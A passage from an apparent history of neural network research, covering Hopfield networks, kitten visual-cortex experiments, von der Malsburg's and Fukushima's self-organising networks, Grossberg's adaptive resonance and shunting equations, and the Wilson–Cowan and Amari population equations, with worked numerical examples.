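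In 1982 the American physicist John Hopfield published the version that became famous. Its units are on or off, which we can write as sᵢ = 1 or −1. The weights come from the product rule, so wᵢⱼ equals wⱼᵢ, and no unit connects to itself. One unit at a time, chosen at random, computes its weighted sum and takes the sign of that sum as its new value. Hopfield assigned each state an energy

E = − the sum of wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs of units

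If a unit's sign is opposite to that of its weighted sum h, switching it lowers the energy E by 2|h|. No update raises E, and the network has finitely many states, so it must eventually stop changing.

For example, if the network stores the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) and starts at (1, 1, −1, 1), the weighted sum of the last unit's inputs is −1 − 1 − 1 = −3. That unit therefore switches to −1, restoring the pattern and lowering the energy from 0 to −6. The proof depends on updating one unit at a time. Two units joined by a weight of 1 and starting at (1, −1) will swap values forever if both update at once, but will settle at (1, 1) or (−1, −1) if one updates first.

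Crosstalk limits this network, as it does the linear one. In Hopfield's simulations, recall became unreliable once the number of random patterns exceeded about 15 per cent of the number of units, so 100 units could hold about 15 patterns. The network may also settle into a mixture of stored patterns.

In October 2024 Hopfield shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with Geoffrey Hinton, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber called the award a prize for plagiarism. He argued that Amari had published the same learning network ten years before Hopfield's 1982 article, which did not credit that work, and that physicists had been studying the underlying model of coupled magnets since the 1920s.

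Hopfield's defenders answer that his contribution was the energy argument, which shows that any network with symmetric weights settles into a stable state when its units are updated one at a time. Physicists already had methods for systems of this kind, and many began studying neural networks after reading him. The Nobel committee's scientific background paper did mention Amari briefly.

Schmidhuber is right about the order of publication, and both networks use the same weights and threshold units. Amari has a better claim than Hopfield to the network as an associative memory, and Nakano's claim is nearly as strong as Amari's. Hopfield has a good claim to the energy argument for this memory and to the wide interest that followed, but the name "Hopfield network" credits him with more than that. The charge of plagiarism needs evidence that Hopfield copied Amari's article. Similarity between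 the two papers is not enough, especially in a field where Kohonen and Anderson had published nearly the same memory in the same year.

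## Learning to see: von der Malsburg's cortex and Fukushima's cognitron

The associative memories stored patterns that an experimenter chose, but an animal's visual system learns without anyone choosing its inputs or saying what each cell should respond to. The visual cortex became the main test of self-organisation, or learning from inputs alone, because physiologists already knew what cells in the adult cortex responded to and could control what a young animal saw.

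### Cells that respond to lines

From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the primary visual cortex of cats, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Many of these cells barely responded to a spot of light but fired strongly at a bar or an edge tilted at a particular angle. A "simple cell" responded to a line at its preferred angle in one place in the visual field, while a "complex cell" responded to such a line anywhere within a small region. "Hypercomplex" cells were more selective still, for instance about where the line ended.

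An electrode pushed straight down through the cortex met cells that all preferred the same angle. Hubel and Wiesel called such a group of cells a column. Neighbouring columns preferred similar angles, so the preferred angle changed gradually as the electrode moved sideways.

Hubel and Wiesel found orientation-selective cells in very young kittens that had never seen anything, though these cells were less sharply tuned than those of adult cats. They concluded in 1963 that the wiring was innate. But an inherited plan would have to be enormous if it specified which cortical cells every incoming fibre should contact. The alternative was that the genes supply a rough network, which neural activity then refines.

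### The striped kittens

In 1970 two laboratories reported that experience could change cells in the visual cortex. Helmut Hirsch and Nico Spinelli raised kittens in goggles that showed vertical stripes to one eye and horizontal stripes to the other. *Development of the Brain depends on the Visual Environment* (Blakemore and Cooper, 1970) notes that all 21 cells with elongated fields responded to only one eye, and 20 of them preferred the angle that eye had seen.

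Blakemore and Cooper kept two kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day, which one spent inside a cylinder painted with vertical stripes and the other inside one with horizontal stripes. After almost 300 hours in the cylinders during their first five months, neither kitten had any cortical cells that responded to lines at right angles to its stripes. Nearly all the cells preferred an angle within 45 degrees of the stripes. Blakemore and Cooper also found no silent patches of cortex, which suggested that the cells had changed their preferences rather than died or gone quiet.

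The result entered the textbooks, but it rested on two cats and on cells that the experimenters had found and tested by hand, knowing how each cat had been raised. Stryker and Sherk (1975) repeated the work in *Modification of cortical orientation selectivity in the cat by restricted visual experience*. They used a computer to present the lines, sampled cells at regular intervals, and did not know which stripes a cat had seen. They found no such bias in cats raised in striped cylinders, but they did confirm the result with goggles.

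They and two colleagues then studied nine cats raised in goggles and reported the results in *Physiological consequences for the cat's visual cortex* (1978). When a cat's two eyes had seen different stripes, most cells had no preferred angle. When both eyes had seen the same stripes, fewer cells than normal were selective, and those that were tended to match the stripes. Some electrode tracks ran through an orderly series of angles interrupted by stretches of unselective cells. This pattern would be expected if cells start out with inherited preferences and lose them when they never see the right lines. The four researchers favoured that explanation but could not rule out that experience had changed the preferences of some cells. In 1976 Sherk and Stryker had also found adult-like columns in kittens with no visual experience, though the responses were weaker and more erratic.

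Later work places the effect of experience between the two camps' positions. *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* (2013) cites a study that photographed activity over large areas of cortex, which avoids the problem of choosing cells. In that study, the experienced angle took up about 60 per cent more cortex than it otherwise would. In *Development and Reorganization of Orientation Representation in the Cat Visual Cortex* (2020), kittens that saw only vertical lines for two weeks also gained cortex for vertical, and the gain was largest when the two weeks began at 27 days of age. So experience does enlarge the share of cortex given to some angles, but the effect is smaller than Blakemore and Cooper reported.

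### A cortex of 338 cells

Christoph von der Malsburg (1973), in *Self-Organization of Orientation Sensitive Cells in the Striate Cortex*, asked whether a randomly wired network could become orderly just by being shown lines. Working at the Max Planck Institute for Biophysical Chemistry in Göttingen, he simulated a sheet of 169 excitatory and 169 inhibitory cells. Each of the 19 points in a hexagonal "retina" connected to every excitatory cell, making 3,211 connections, which he gave random strengths. A cell fired if its total input exceeded a threshold of 1, and its output was the excess.

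The connections within the sheet were the same everywhere and never changed. Each active excitatory cell excited its immediate neighbours, both excitatory and inhibitory, and each inhibitory cell suppressed the excitatory cells one step further out. This form of lateral inhibition made cells fire in small clusters.

The stimuli were nine bars of light at different angles, each covering seven of the 19 points. After each one, von der Malsburg applied Hebb's rule to the connections from the retina and then rescaled all the connections into each cell so that their total stayed the same:

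1. Δwᵢ = h · vᵢ · y, where vᵢ is the activity of retinal point i, y is the output of the cortical cell, and h is 0.05.
2. Multiply every weight into the cell by the same factor, so that the 19 weights again add up to 2.375.

Their average weight was therefore 0.125, so seven average weights added up to 0.875, just under the threshold. At first, a cell usually fired only if its random weights happened to favour a bar or its neighbours helped.

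Von der Malsburg counted a round of all nine bars as one step of learning. He classified each excitatory cell by whether it responded to no bars, to one unbroken range of neighbouring angles, or to separate ranges:

| | No response | One range of angles | Separate ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 12 | 87 | 70 |
| After 20 steps (180 presentations) | 43 | 118 | 8 |
| After 100 steps (900 presentations) | 21 | 147 | 1 |

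Cells that preferred similar angles ended up side by side, and in some rows of the sheet the preferred angle turned steadily from cell to cell, as Hubel and Wiesel had found. Columns formed without being built into the network, because cells in a cluster fired together and so learned the same bars.

The cells became less selective than the abstract suggests. According to the abstract, they became sensitive to one orientation, but after 100 learning steps only 8 cells responded to a single bar, and the most common range was three neighbouring bars. Half the cells already responded to a single range of angles before any learning, because neighbouring bars share several retinal points and a cell that responds to one will probably respond to the next. Von der Malsburg compared these cells with those of Hubel and Wiesel's inexperienced kittens. Learning mainly removed responses to a second range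 of angles, and it left more cells silent than before.

He also tested how robust the learning was. At every presentation he added random input strong enough to swamp the differences between bars. The untrained sheet responded quite differently each time it was shown the same bar, but after 20 steps its responses were much steadier. When he tripled twelve connections in a trained network, further training brought nearly all of them back close to their old values, because the cell's other connections still determined what it fired at. He thought this might explain why artificially induced changes in real synapses kept fading after hours or days, which critics had taken as evidence against learning by synapses.

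The trained network also responded weakly to unfamiliar patterns. When a test pattern shared at most two of its seven points with any of the bars, the response was smaller than before training. Von der Malsburg called the kittens' blindness to unseen angles a "prediction" of his model, in quotation marks, since the experiment had come first. The match looked weaker after 1975. The model is a better fit for a moderate effect on a cortex that starts with some selectivity than for the total loss that Blakemore and Cooper had reported.

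The simulation is limited in what it can show about lines because every retinal point connected to every cortical cell, so the network had no information about which points lay next to each other. As von der Malsburg himself noted, any nine patterns that overlapped in the same way would have produced the same result, whether or not they looked like bars. The network sorted patterns by how many points they shared, and it separated the bars by orientation because they differed in nothing else.

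### Why a fixed total makes a cell specialise

Suppose a cell has four input lines whose weights add up to 1. Pattern A activates the first two lines and pattern B the last two. The threshold is 0.3, the learning constant is 0.5, and the starting weights are 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20, so the cell responds to both patterns but more strongly to A.

The first presentation of A gives a sum of 0.6 and an output of 0.3. Hebb's rule adds 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to each of the first two weights, which become 0.45. The total is now 1.3, and dividing every weight by 1.3 brings it back to 1. Presenting A and B in turn gives:

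| Pattern | Sum | Output | First two weights afterwards | Last two weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| A | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.23 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| A | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

After three presentations, B no longer reaches the threshold, so the small initial preference for A has become complete and B can no longer change the weights. Each further presentation of A weakens B's lines.

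Without the rescaling, the same first four presentations would leave the first two weights at 0.75 and the last two at 0.35. The cell would respond to A with a sum of 1.5 and to B with 0.7, and both sums would keep growing because plain Hebbian learning makes a cell respond more strongly to everything it already responds to.

A cell that began with a slight preference for B would become tuned to B instead. In a real or simulated cortex, it is partly these random differences and partly the inhibition that keep the cells from all learning the same pattern. The inhibition keeps most of the cells in the sheet silent for any one bar, which leaves them free to learn another.

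Later writers call these methods competitive learning because the units compete to respond and only the winners learn. Carpenter (1992), in *Neural Network Models for Pattern Recognition and Associative Memory*, traces the approach to the learning matrix, a grid of wires that the German engineer Karl Steinbuch designed around 1960. During training, the operator of Steinbuch's device chose which output wire would represent a pattern, whereas in von der Malsburg's sheet the cells' own activity determined which cells would represent it.

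Von der Malsburg suggested that a neuron's limited surface could keep the total strength of its synapses roughly constant. This is a reasonable idea, but he kept the total constant in his model because doing so worked. He thought that training the inhibitory connections might serve the same purpose. He also saw a flaw in the result. The excitatory cells' average response to the bars rose from 0.25 to 1.8 during learning, an increase that a real cortex would have to prevent.

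### Maps between eye and brain

Neighbouring points of the retina connect to neighbouring points in the brain, forming an orderly map. In frogs and fish this map lies in the optic tectum, on the roof of the midbrain. Roger Sperry, an American neurobiologist, had proposed that each fibre from the eye carries a chemical label and grows towards the tectal cell with the matching label. But when an experimenter removes half of a fish's tectum, the fibres from the whole retina can regrow into a compressed map on the remaining half, which would not happen if the labels on individual cells were fixed.

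In *How Patterned Neural Connections Can Be Set Up by Self-Organization* (1976), David Willshaw, who had designed the Associative Net, and von der Malsburg needed only information about which cells are neighbours. They assumed that neighbouring cells in the retina tend to be active together, that neighbouring cells in the tectum excite one another, and that synapses follow a Hebbian rule.

Suppose retinal cells 1, 2 and 3 lie in a row and cell 1 has, by chance, the strongest connection to a tectal cell T. When 1 and 2 fire together, T fires and excites its neighbours, and the connections from both 1 and 2 to this small patch strengthen. When 2 and 3 fire together, they activate the same patch, so cell 3's connections to it strengthen too. If competition for synaptic strength prevents all three from connecting mainly to T, their connections spread across the tectum in the same order as the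 cells in the retina, without any cell carrying a label for its position.

Such a map could grow the right way round or upside down, since either keeps neighbours together. In the simulations the earliest connections decided the orientation, and the rest of the map grew outwards from them step by step. Willshaw and von der Malsburg described this as matching whole systems instead of individual cells, which also explains how a whole retina could fit itself to half a tectum. They noted that molecules exchanged between neighbouring cells could carry the same information as shared activity.

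Biologists have since found both mechanisms. Graded chemical signals in the retina and tectum lay out a rough map, and waves of spontaneous activity that cross the retina before the eyes can see help to refine it. Such waves could also make cortical cells selective before birth or in the dark, so activity may still have shaped the selective cells found in kittens with no visual experience.

In 1982 Kohonen presented his self-organising maps as a generalisation of this work to signals of any kind. In his version, the unit that responds most strongly to an input learns together with its neighbours, so nearby units come to represent similar inputs.

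### Learning that forgets

In two articles published in 1976, Stephen Grossberg examined when competitive learning is stable. In 1972 he had published equations that closely resembled von der Malsburg's equations for the activity of the cells. He proved that the learning settles if the inputs are few compared with the number of cells, or fall into a few well-separated groups. He also showed by example that it may not settle when the inputs are many or keep changing.

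The fixed total weight that makes a cell specialise also makes it forget. Suppose a cell has learned the pattern that activates lines 1 and 2, so its weights on lines 1 to 4 are ½, ½, 0 and 0. Suppose also that learning is fast enough to move the weights all the way to any pattern the cell wins. A new pattern activates lines 2 and 3. The cell's weighted sum is ½, more than any other cell's, so it wins and its weights become 0, ½, ½ and 0. It then wins a pattern on lines 3 and 4 in the same way, and its weights become 0, 0, ½ and ½. If the first pattern returns, the cell doesn't respond to it at all, even though no error occurred at any stage.

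Slower learning postpones this, but the cell then drifts towards an average of the patterns it has won and loses some of its selectivity. Another option is to stop learning after a while, as seems to happen in the visual cortex, where striped surroundings have a strong effect only early in life. But an adult brain goes on learning without losing everything it knew. Grossberg later called the problem of doing both the stability–plasticity dilemma.

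His remedy was adaptive resonance theory. Its best-known form is a network that he and Gail Carpenter published in 1987 for patterns of on-off signals. It adds connections that run back from the category cells to the input, and it works as follows:

1. The input activates the category cell whose weights match it best.
2. This cell sends back the pattern it has stored, which acts as an expectation.
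3. The network computes what proportion of the input's active lines also appear in the stored pattern.
4. If the proportion reaches a set level, called the vigilance, the two layers keep each other active. Grossberg called this state resonance. Only now do the weights change, and the stored pattern shrinks to the lines that it shares with the input.
5. If the proportion falls short, a reset signal silences the category cell while the input lasts, and the next best cell gets a turn. If none matches well enough, an unused cell takes the input.

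In the example above, the cell has stored lines 1 and 2 and the input is lines 2 and 3, so half of the input's lines match. With the vigilance at 0.7, the network resets and assigns the new pattern to a fresh cell, leaving the old memory unchanged. With the vigilance at 0.4, the cell accepts the input and keeps only line 2 in its memory.

Either way, the stored patterns must eventually stop changing. Each can lose lines but never regain them, so it can change only as many times as it has lines to lose. This stability has drawbacks. High vigilance uses up cells quickly, and once none are left, the network cannot learn a pattern unlike those it has stored. With low vigilance, noise can remove most of a stored pattern, as it did when only line 2 remained. The categories also depend on the order in which the inputs arrive.

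Adaptive resonance fits the many connections that run backwards from higher to lower areas of the visual cortex, but many other theories fit them equally well, and the reset is harder to find in a real brain. Grossberg's account of the problem, that new learning can erase old learning, has held up better than any single solution. Multilayer networks trained by back-propagation also tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones.

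### The cognitron

Von der Malsburg had trained one layer, but Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK in Tokyo, wanted a network in which every layer learned. He wrote that researchers had found the three-layered perceptron less capable than they had first hoped, and that adding layers would help if someone knew how to train them. He saw problems with both earlier approaches to training. If a teacher guides the learning, it has to tell every cell in the intermediate layers what to do, and he found it hard to imagine such a teacher inside a brain. If synapses simply strengthen whenever the two cells they connect are active, a network of several layers would probably need very elaborate starting connections.

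Fukushima (1975) proposed a different condition in *Cognitron*. The synapse from cell x to cell y strengthens only if x fires and no cell in the vicinity of y fires more strongly than y. Only the most active cell in each small neighbourhood therefore learns, so neighbouring cells that receive almost the same inputs end up learning different things. If that cell dies, the next most active one learns to respond in its place. Fukushima guessed that a glial cell, one of the supporting cells of the brain, might give a limited supply of some nutrient to the most active neuron within its reach.

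All the modifiable connections in the cognitron start at zero, so at first nothing fires and no cell can win. When no cell wins, every cell in the neighbourhood learns from the input, but slowly. Small differences between the cells' input areas then grow until some cells win.

Both excitatory and inhibitory connections strengthen, which would normally make the activity explode or die out. Fukushima avoided this with a cell whose output depends on a ratio. If e is the total excitation and h the total inhibition, the output is

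(1 + e) / (1 + h) − 1

or zero if this is negative. When e and h are large, the output is close to e/h − 1. He set the learning so that repeating a pattern adds exactly twice as much to its excitation as to its inhibition. The ratio e/h then approaches 2 and the output approaches 1, however long the training lasts. With h = 1 and e = 2 the output is 0.5, and with h = 99 and e = 198 it is 0.99.

The inhibition also makes the cell selective, because it depends on the average activity of the inputs and not on which of them are active. If every input counts equally, a different pattern of the same size produces the same inhibition as the learned pattern but excites the cell only through the lines the two patterns share. If they share half of their lines, e equals h and the output is zero.

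Fukushima simulated an input layer and three layers above it, each with 144 excitatory cells in a 12 by 12 square. A cell received signals from a 5 by 5 area of the layer below. Every fibre also had a second branch that ended at a somewhat random place, so that cells in the top layer could receive signals from the whole picture. He showed the network the digits 0 to 4 in turn, 20 times. By the end, most cells in the top layer responded to only one digit.

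To see what a top cell had learned, he ran the simulation backwards, switching on that one cell and letting its activity flow down through the connections to the input layer. For a cell that came to respond to "2", nothing appeared during the first three cycles. From the fourth to the sixth there was a faint mixture of 0, 1 and 2. After the seventh the picture increasingly resembled a 2, and by about the fifteenth it had stopped changing.

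The cognitron's top cells were less selective when it learned letters that resembled each other. After it learned X, Y, T and Z, many of these cells responded to two or more of the letters, and one responded to X, Y and Z because all three share a line. No single cell was always enough to identify the letter, but the set of active cells was.

In 1975 the cognitron learned in several layers, which few people had thought possible. This bears on Minsky and Papert's hunch that extending the perceptron to many layers would be "sterile", but does not refute it. A network without a teacher learns whatever recurs in its inputs, and nobody can set it a task such as parity. The simulation was also a mild test, since Fukushima tested the network on the few figures it had trained on, in the same positions.

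The cognitron's weak point was position. It treated a "2" moved a few squares to the side as a different pattern. This was Rosenblatt's old problem of the triangle at the top and the triangle at the bottom of the retina, and extra layers had not solved it. Fukushima wrote in 1975 that a practical pattern recogniser would need another device in front of the cognitron to bring each figure to a standard position and size.

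### The neocognitron

Five years later, in *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) built the solution into the network. He took the idea from Hubel and Wiesel's proposal that complex cells collect signals from simple cells that prefer the same angle at slightly different places. His network alternates layers of S-cells and C-cells, named after simple and complex cells. The S-cells detect features, and the C-cells make the detection less dependent on position.

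The S-cells form sheets, which Fukushima called planes. All the cells in a plane have the same incoming weights, but each cell applies them to a different part of the picture. One plane might detect the pointed top of an "A" anywhere in the picture, and another the place where a crossbar meets a leg. A C-cell receives signals from a small patch of one S-plane and responds if at least one S-cell in the patch responds strongly. Suppose the pointed top is at position 4 and a C-cell covers positions 2 to 6. If the letter moves one square to the right, the S-cell at position 5 responds instead of the one at position 4, and the C-cell keeps firing.

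The next pair of layers does the same with combinations of features. One of its S-cells may respond when the pointed top lies above two junctions in roughly the right arrangement. Each stage tolerates a little more displacement and covers more of the picture, until a C-cell in the last layer responds to an "A" wherever it is. Because each stage allows small shifts separately, the top of a letter can shift slightly in one direction and the bottom in another, so the network also tolerates distorted letters.

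Training works much as in the cognitron, except that planes compete instead of single cells. When a picture appears, the strongest S-cell in each small region across all the planes becomes a candidate. If a plane has several candidates, it keeps only the strongest. That cell's connections strengthen, and every other cell in its plane receives the same changes, so the plane can then detect the learned feature anywhere in the picture.

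Sharing weights also reduces the number the network has to learn. Fukushima's simulation had a 16 by 16 input and three stages, each with 24 planes of S-cells and 24 of C-cells. The S-cells received about 1.13 million excitatory connections, but because the cells in a plane shared their weights, the network had only 29,400 different excitatory weights to learn.

He trained it on the digits 0 to 4, each shown 20 times at random positions. Afterwards each digit activated one of the 24 cells in the last layer, and no cell responded to two digits. The response stayed the same when he moved a digit, stretched it a little, left out part of it or added some noise. The network could also learn to tell apart X, Y, T and Z, which had left many of the cognitron's cells undecided. It could learn all ten digits, but only with carefully tuned settings and a skilful order of presentation. Fukushima blamed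 the small number of planes, which he could not increase because his computer had too little memory.

The neocognitron is only partly plausible as a model of the brain. Its layers imitate a hierarchy that Fukushima knew was not entirely accurate, since some complex cells receive signals directly from the relay station between eye and cortex. Its shared weights are a bigger problem, because when one cell learns, cells elsewhere in its plane must change in exactly the same way, and nobody knows how distant synapses could copy each other. Fukushima admitted he did not know either, but he pointed to the orderly regrowth of connections from the eye as a hint that something similar might happen. This is weak support, because Willshaw and von der Malsburg's model produces an orderly map without any copying.

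### What image networks took from it

In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained a network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. Like the neocognitron, it had planes of feature detectors with shared weights, and deeper layers that recorded positions more coarsely. It had about 64,700 connections but only 9,760 different weights, and it misread about 5 per cent of the digits in a separate test set. The main change from the neocognitron was that LeCun's group trained the network by back-propagation on labelled examples, so errors at the output were used to adjust the feature detectors in every layer below.

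Such networks became known as convolutional networks, after the mathematical name for applying one set of weights at every position. They became the standard tool for recognising images after 2012, when one trained on about 1.2 million photographs won a large competition with an error rate of 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. Its units output zero for a negative sum and the sum itself for a positive one, a function Fukushima had already used in both his networks. Most convolutional networks replaced his C-cells with a simpler operation that passes on the largest signal in a patch.

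Another source of the shared weights was the 1985 report on back-propagation by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, who used them in a network that had to tell a T from a C wherever it appeared. This was one small example, five years after Fukushima had based a whole multilayer network on shared weights. Since about 2020 many image systems have used a different design, the transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. It has no fixed hierarchy of small windows, but it still applies the same weights to every patch.

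## Equations for the activity of whole populations of neurons

Von der Malsburg and Fukushima studied what a network could learn. Other theorists of the 1970s left learning aside and studied how activity in a network changes over time, including whether it dies out, outlasts the input that caused it or settles into a rhythm. They used differential equations, which give how fast a quantity is changing.

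Jack Cowan became the leading figure in this work at the University of Chicago. When he asked for advice as a graduate student at MIT in 1962, McCulloch recommended logic and Pitts recommended differential equations, according to *Stochastic Network Models in Neuroscience*, a 2016 tribute to Cowan. Cowan followed Pitts's advice. He also compared nerve cells to animal populations, with excitatory cells as the prey and inhibitory cells as the predators. More prey feed more predators, which then reduce the prey.

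### The Wilson–Cowan equations

Cells that lie close together in the cortex often respond almost identically to the same stimulus, as Hubel and Wiesel's columns show. Wilson and Cowan (1972), in *Excitatory and Inhibitory Interactions in Localized Populations of Model Neurons*, therefore ignored single cells and described a small patch of tissue by two numbers. E is the proportion of its excitatory cells that fire per unit of time, and I is the same proportion for its inhibitory cells. Zero stands for the ordinary background activity of resting tissue. The equations are

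τₑ dE/dt = −E + (kₑ − rₑE) · Sₑ(c₁E − c₂I + P)

τᵢ dI/dt = −I + (kᵢ − rᵢI) · Sᵢ(c₃E − c₄I + Q)

- The time constants τₑ and τᵢ, around 10 milliseconds, set the speed of change. The terms −E and −I make activity fade when nothing sustains it.
- c₁E − c₂I + P is the average input to an excitatory cell. It consists of excitation from other excitatory cells, minus inhibition, plus an input P from outside the patch. The constants c₁ to c₄ measure how densely the two kinds of cell connect, and Q is the outside input to the inhibitory cells.
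- S gives the proportion of cells that such an input would push over their thresholds. It is an S-shaped curve, because a weak input fires hardly any cells and a very strong one can do no more than fire them all.
- (kₑ − rₑE) is roughly the share of excitatory cells that are ready to fire. A neuron that has just fired cannot fire again for a millisecond or two. The constant kₑ is the highest value of Sₑ, a little under 1.

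For S they used the smooth curve that later appeared in back-propagation, shifted down so that no input gives no response:

S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(x − θ))) − 1/(1 + e^(aθ))

Here θ is the input at which the curve is steepest, and a sets the steepness. Any other S-shaped curve gives the same kinds of behaviour.

Earlier models had mostly described a patch of neurons with a single number, even when some of its connections were inhibitory. The best known was published by R. L. Beurle in 1956. In a 2021 retrospective, Wilson recalled that Beurle's model had no inhibition, so a wave of activity that was slightly too strong grew until every cell was firing, and one that was slightly too weak died away.

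### Two stable states

In one of Wilson and Cowan's examples, c₁ = 12, c₂ = 4, c₃ = 13 and c₄ = 11. The excitatory curve has a = 1.2 and θ = 2.8, the inhibitory curve has a = 1 and θ = 4, both r's are 1, and there is no outside input. E and I then stay constant at three points:

| State | E | I | After a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting | 0 | 0 | returns |
| Middle | 0.19 | 0.07 | moves to one of the other two |
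| Active | 0.44 | 0.23 | returns |

In the active state, the input to an excitatory cell is 12 × 0.44 − 4 × 0.23, or about 4.4, which is enough to fire 0.83 of the cells that are ready to fire. About 0.53 of all the excitatory cells are ready, and 0.53 × 0.83 is 0.44, so the activity sustains itself.

An outside input P above about 0.3 eliminates the resting state, and the patch switches to the active one. When the input stops, the patch stays active. It returns to rest only if P falls below about −0.4, which requires inhibition. Between these values, its state depends on its history, a property called hysteresis. This gives the patch a simple short-term memory without changing any synapse. The memory also resists noise, because an input that is too weak or too brief doesn't switch the patch.

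The condition for two stable states is easy to derive when the patch is halfway up its S-curve. If k and r are 1, a constant E requires S = E/(1 − E), so E = ⅓ when S = ½. To hold E slightly higher, S must rise by 9/4 times the increase in E. The curve's slope there is a/4, so the input must rise by 9/a times the increase in E. The excitatory cells themselves supply c₁ times that increase. If c₁ is greater than 9/a, a small rise in E produces more input than is needed to sustain it, and activity keeps growing until the curve flattens. In the example, 9/a is 7.5 and c₁ is 12. The condition involves only excitatory cells, but Wilson and Cowan found patches with three stable states when inhibition was also strong.

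### Rhythms

A second example has c₁ = 16, c₂ = 12, c₃ = 15 and c₄ = 3, so inhibitory cells act much more strongly on excitatory ones, and less on each other, than in the first. With a steady input of P = 1.25, the two equations balance only at an unstable point near E = 0.20 and I = 0.11. The activity can neither settle there nor grow without limit, so it oscillates. Excitatory cells excite one another and E rises. This raises I after a delay, until inhibition brings E down. The inhibitory cells then receive less excitation, so I falls, and the steady input makes E rise again.

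Wilson and Cowan found that a weak steady input produces no rhythm and a very strong one produces constant high activity. At strengths in between, the activity oscillates, and both its frequency and its average level rise with the input. They also proved that any patch of tissue that can oscillate under some inputs will have two stable states under others. A general input from elsewhere in the brain could therefore change how the same tissue responds to a stimulus.

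### Faint and strong inputs

Stephen Grossberg came to equations of this sort from psychology. In an interview in *Talking Nets* (Anderson and Rosenfeld, 1998), he dated his first version to 1957–58, his first year at Dartmouth College, when he knew no neurophysiology. He was trying to explain why people who learn a list find the middle harder than the ends. He needed a quickly changing quantity for each item and a slowly changing one for each link between items. Only afterwards did friends studying medicine tell him about cells and synapses. The earliest written version is a monograph of 1964, and journal articles followed from 1967. In its simplest form, his additive equation is

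dxᵢ/dt = −Axᵢ + the sum of f(xⱼ)zⱼᵢ over all cells j + Jᵢ

where xᵢ is the activity of cell i, A its rate of decay, f(xⱼ) the signal that cell j sends, zⱼᵢ the weight of the connection and Jᵢ the input from outside.

Many people call this equation the Hopfield model, because Hopfield used it in 1984 for a version of his memory with graded responses. After Hopfield's Nobel Prize, Grossberg protested in *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes* that his own articles of 1967 to 1972 had introduced it. He is right about the equation. In 1983, Grossberg and Michael Cohen also published an energy function for a wider class of such networks, a year after Hopfield's energy function for on-off units and a year before his one for graded units.

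The additive equation has a weakness as a model of real cells, whose activity has a limited range. When the light on a scene changes, the relative brightness of its surfaces stays the same, because each surface reflects a fixed share of the light that reaches it. Cells lose this pattern if each one responds only to its own input. Faint inputs are lost in the cells' random activity, and strong ones drive every cell to its maximum. Grossberg called this the noise–saturation dilemma.

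His answer, set out in Grossberg (2013), in *Recurrent neural networks*, starts from what a cell would need to know. If the total input to all the cells is T and cell i receives Jᵢ = pᵢT, its share pᵢ is Jᵢ/T. The share goes up when its own input rises and down when any other input rises, so a cell that registers its share should be excited by its own input and inhibited by all the rest. Suppose the cell has B sites that can be active, of which xᵢ are. Its own input activates sites that are still inactive, and the other inputs switch off active ones:

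dxᵢ/dt = −Axᵢ + (B − xᵢ)Jᵢ − xᵢ · (the sum of all the other inputs)

Collecting the terms that contain xᵢ gives dxᵢ/dt = −(A + T)xᵢ + BJᵢ. When the activity stops changing, the left side is zero, so

xᵢ = BJᵢ/(A + T) = pᵢ · BT/(A + T)

The second factor is the same for every cell and never exceeds B. However strong the input, each cell's activity is therefore its share of the total, multiplied by a common factor. Without inhibition from the other inputs, the result would be BJᵢ/(A + Jᵢ). With A = 10, B = 100 and two cells that receive 20 and 80 per cent of the input:

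| Total input | Without inhibition | With inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 and 44 | 10 and 40 |
| 100 | 67 and 89 | 18 and 73 |
| 1,000 | 95 and 99 | 20 and 79 |

The inhibition works because the equation multiplies it by the cell's activity. Grossberg called this a shunting equation, and it has the same form as the standard equation for the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. If the inhibition were subtracted instead, as in the additive equation, the first cell's activity would fall below zero and the second's would still grow in proportion to the input.

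The formula handles strong inputs better than faint ones. At a total input of 0.1 the two cells reach only 0.2 and 0.8, still in the right proportion but easily lost in noise. Grossberg used feedback to deal with noise. *Contour Enhancement, Short Term Memory, and Constancies in Reverberating Neural Networks* (Grossberg, 1973) describes a network in which each cell excites itself and inhibits the others, so that the network can hold a pattern after the input has stopped. The stored pattern depends on how a cell's signal grows with its activity. If the signal is proportional to the activity, the network keeps the pattern exactly but amplifies noise as well. If the signal grows faster than the activity, the network suppresses noise, but only the most active cell stays active. An S-shaped signal is a useful compromise, in which activity below a certain level disappears and the network sharpens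 and stores the rest. Grossberg later built adaptive resonance theory on circuits of this kind.

He objected that the Wilson–Cowan equations can saturate because they add up excitation and inhibition before applying the S-curve. Wilson considers this saturation a strength because it keeps activity within bounds. It does little harm when two populations represent a whole patch, but it matters more when the differences between cells carry the information.

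### A bump of activity that stays in place

The 1972 equations describe one patch. In 1973 Wilson and Cowan extended them to a sheet of tissue in which connections thin out with distance, and found by simulation that activity could persist in one region of the sheet. Four years later, Amari, who had analysed associative memories in 1972, explained mathematically how this can happen. Amari (1977), in *Dynamics of Pattern Formation in Lateral-Inhibition Type Neural Fields*, treated the tissue as a continuous line. If u(x, t) is the average voltage of the cells at position x, then

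τ ∂u/∂t = −u + ∫ w(x − y) f[u(y)] dy + h + s(x, t)

The cells at y fire at their full rate if u is above zero there and don't fire otherwise, so f is 1 or 0. The function w gives the effect of cells on others at a given distance, which is positive for near neighbours and negative further away. The constant h, usually negative, is the level u settles to when nothing excites the cells, and s is the outside input.

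Suppose s is zero and only the cells in a stretch of length a are firing. At the edge of the stretch u must be exactly zero. If W(a) is the total effect on an edge cell of all the firing cells, the stretch keeps its length when

W(a) + h = 0

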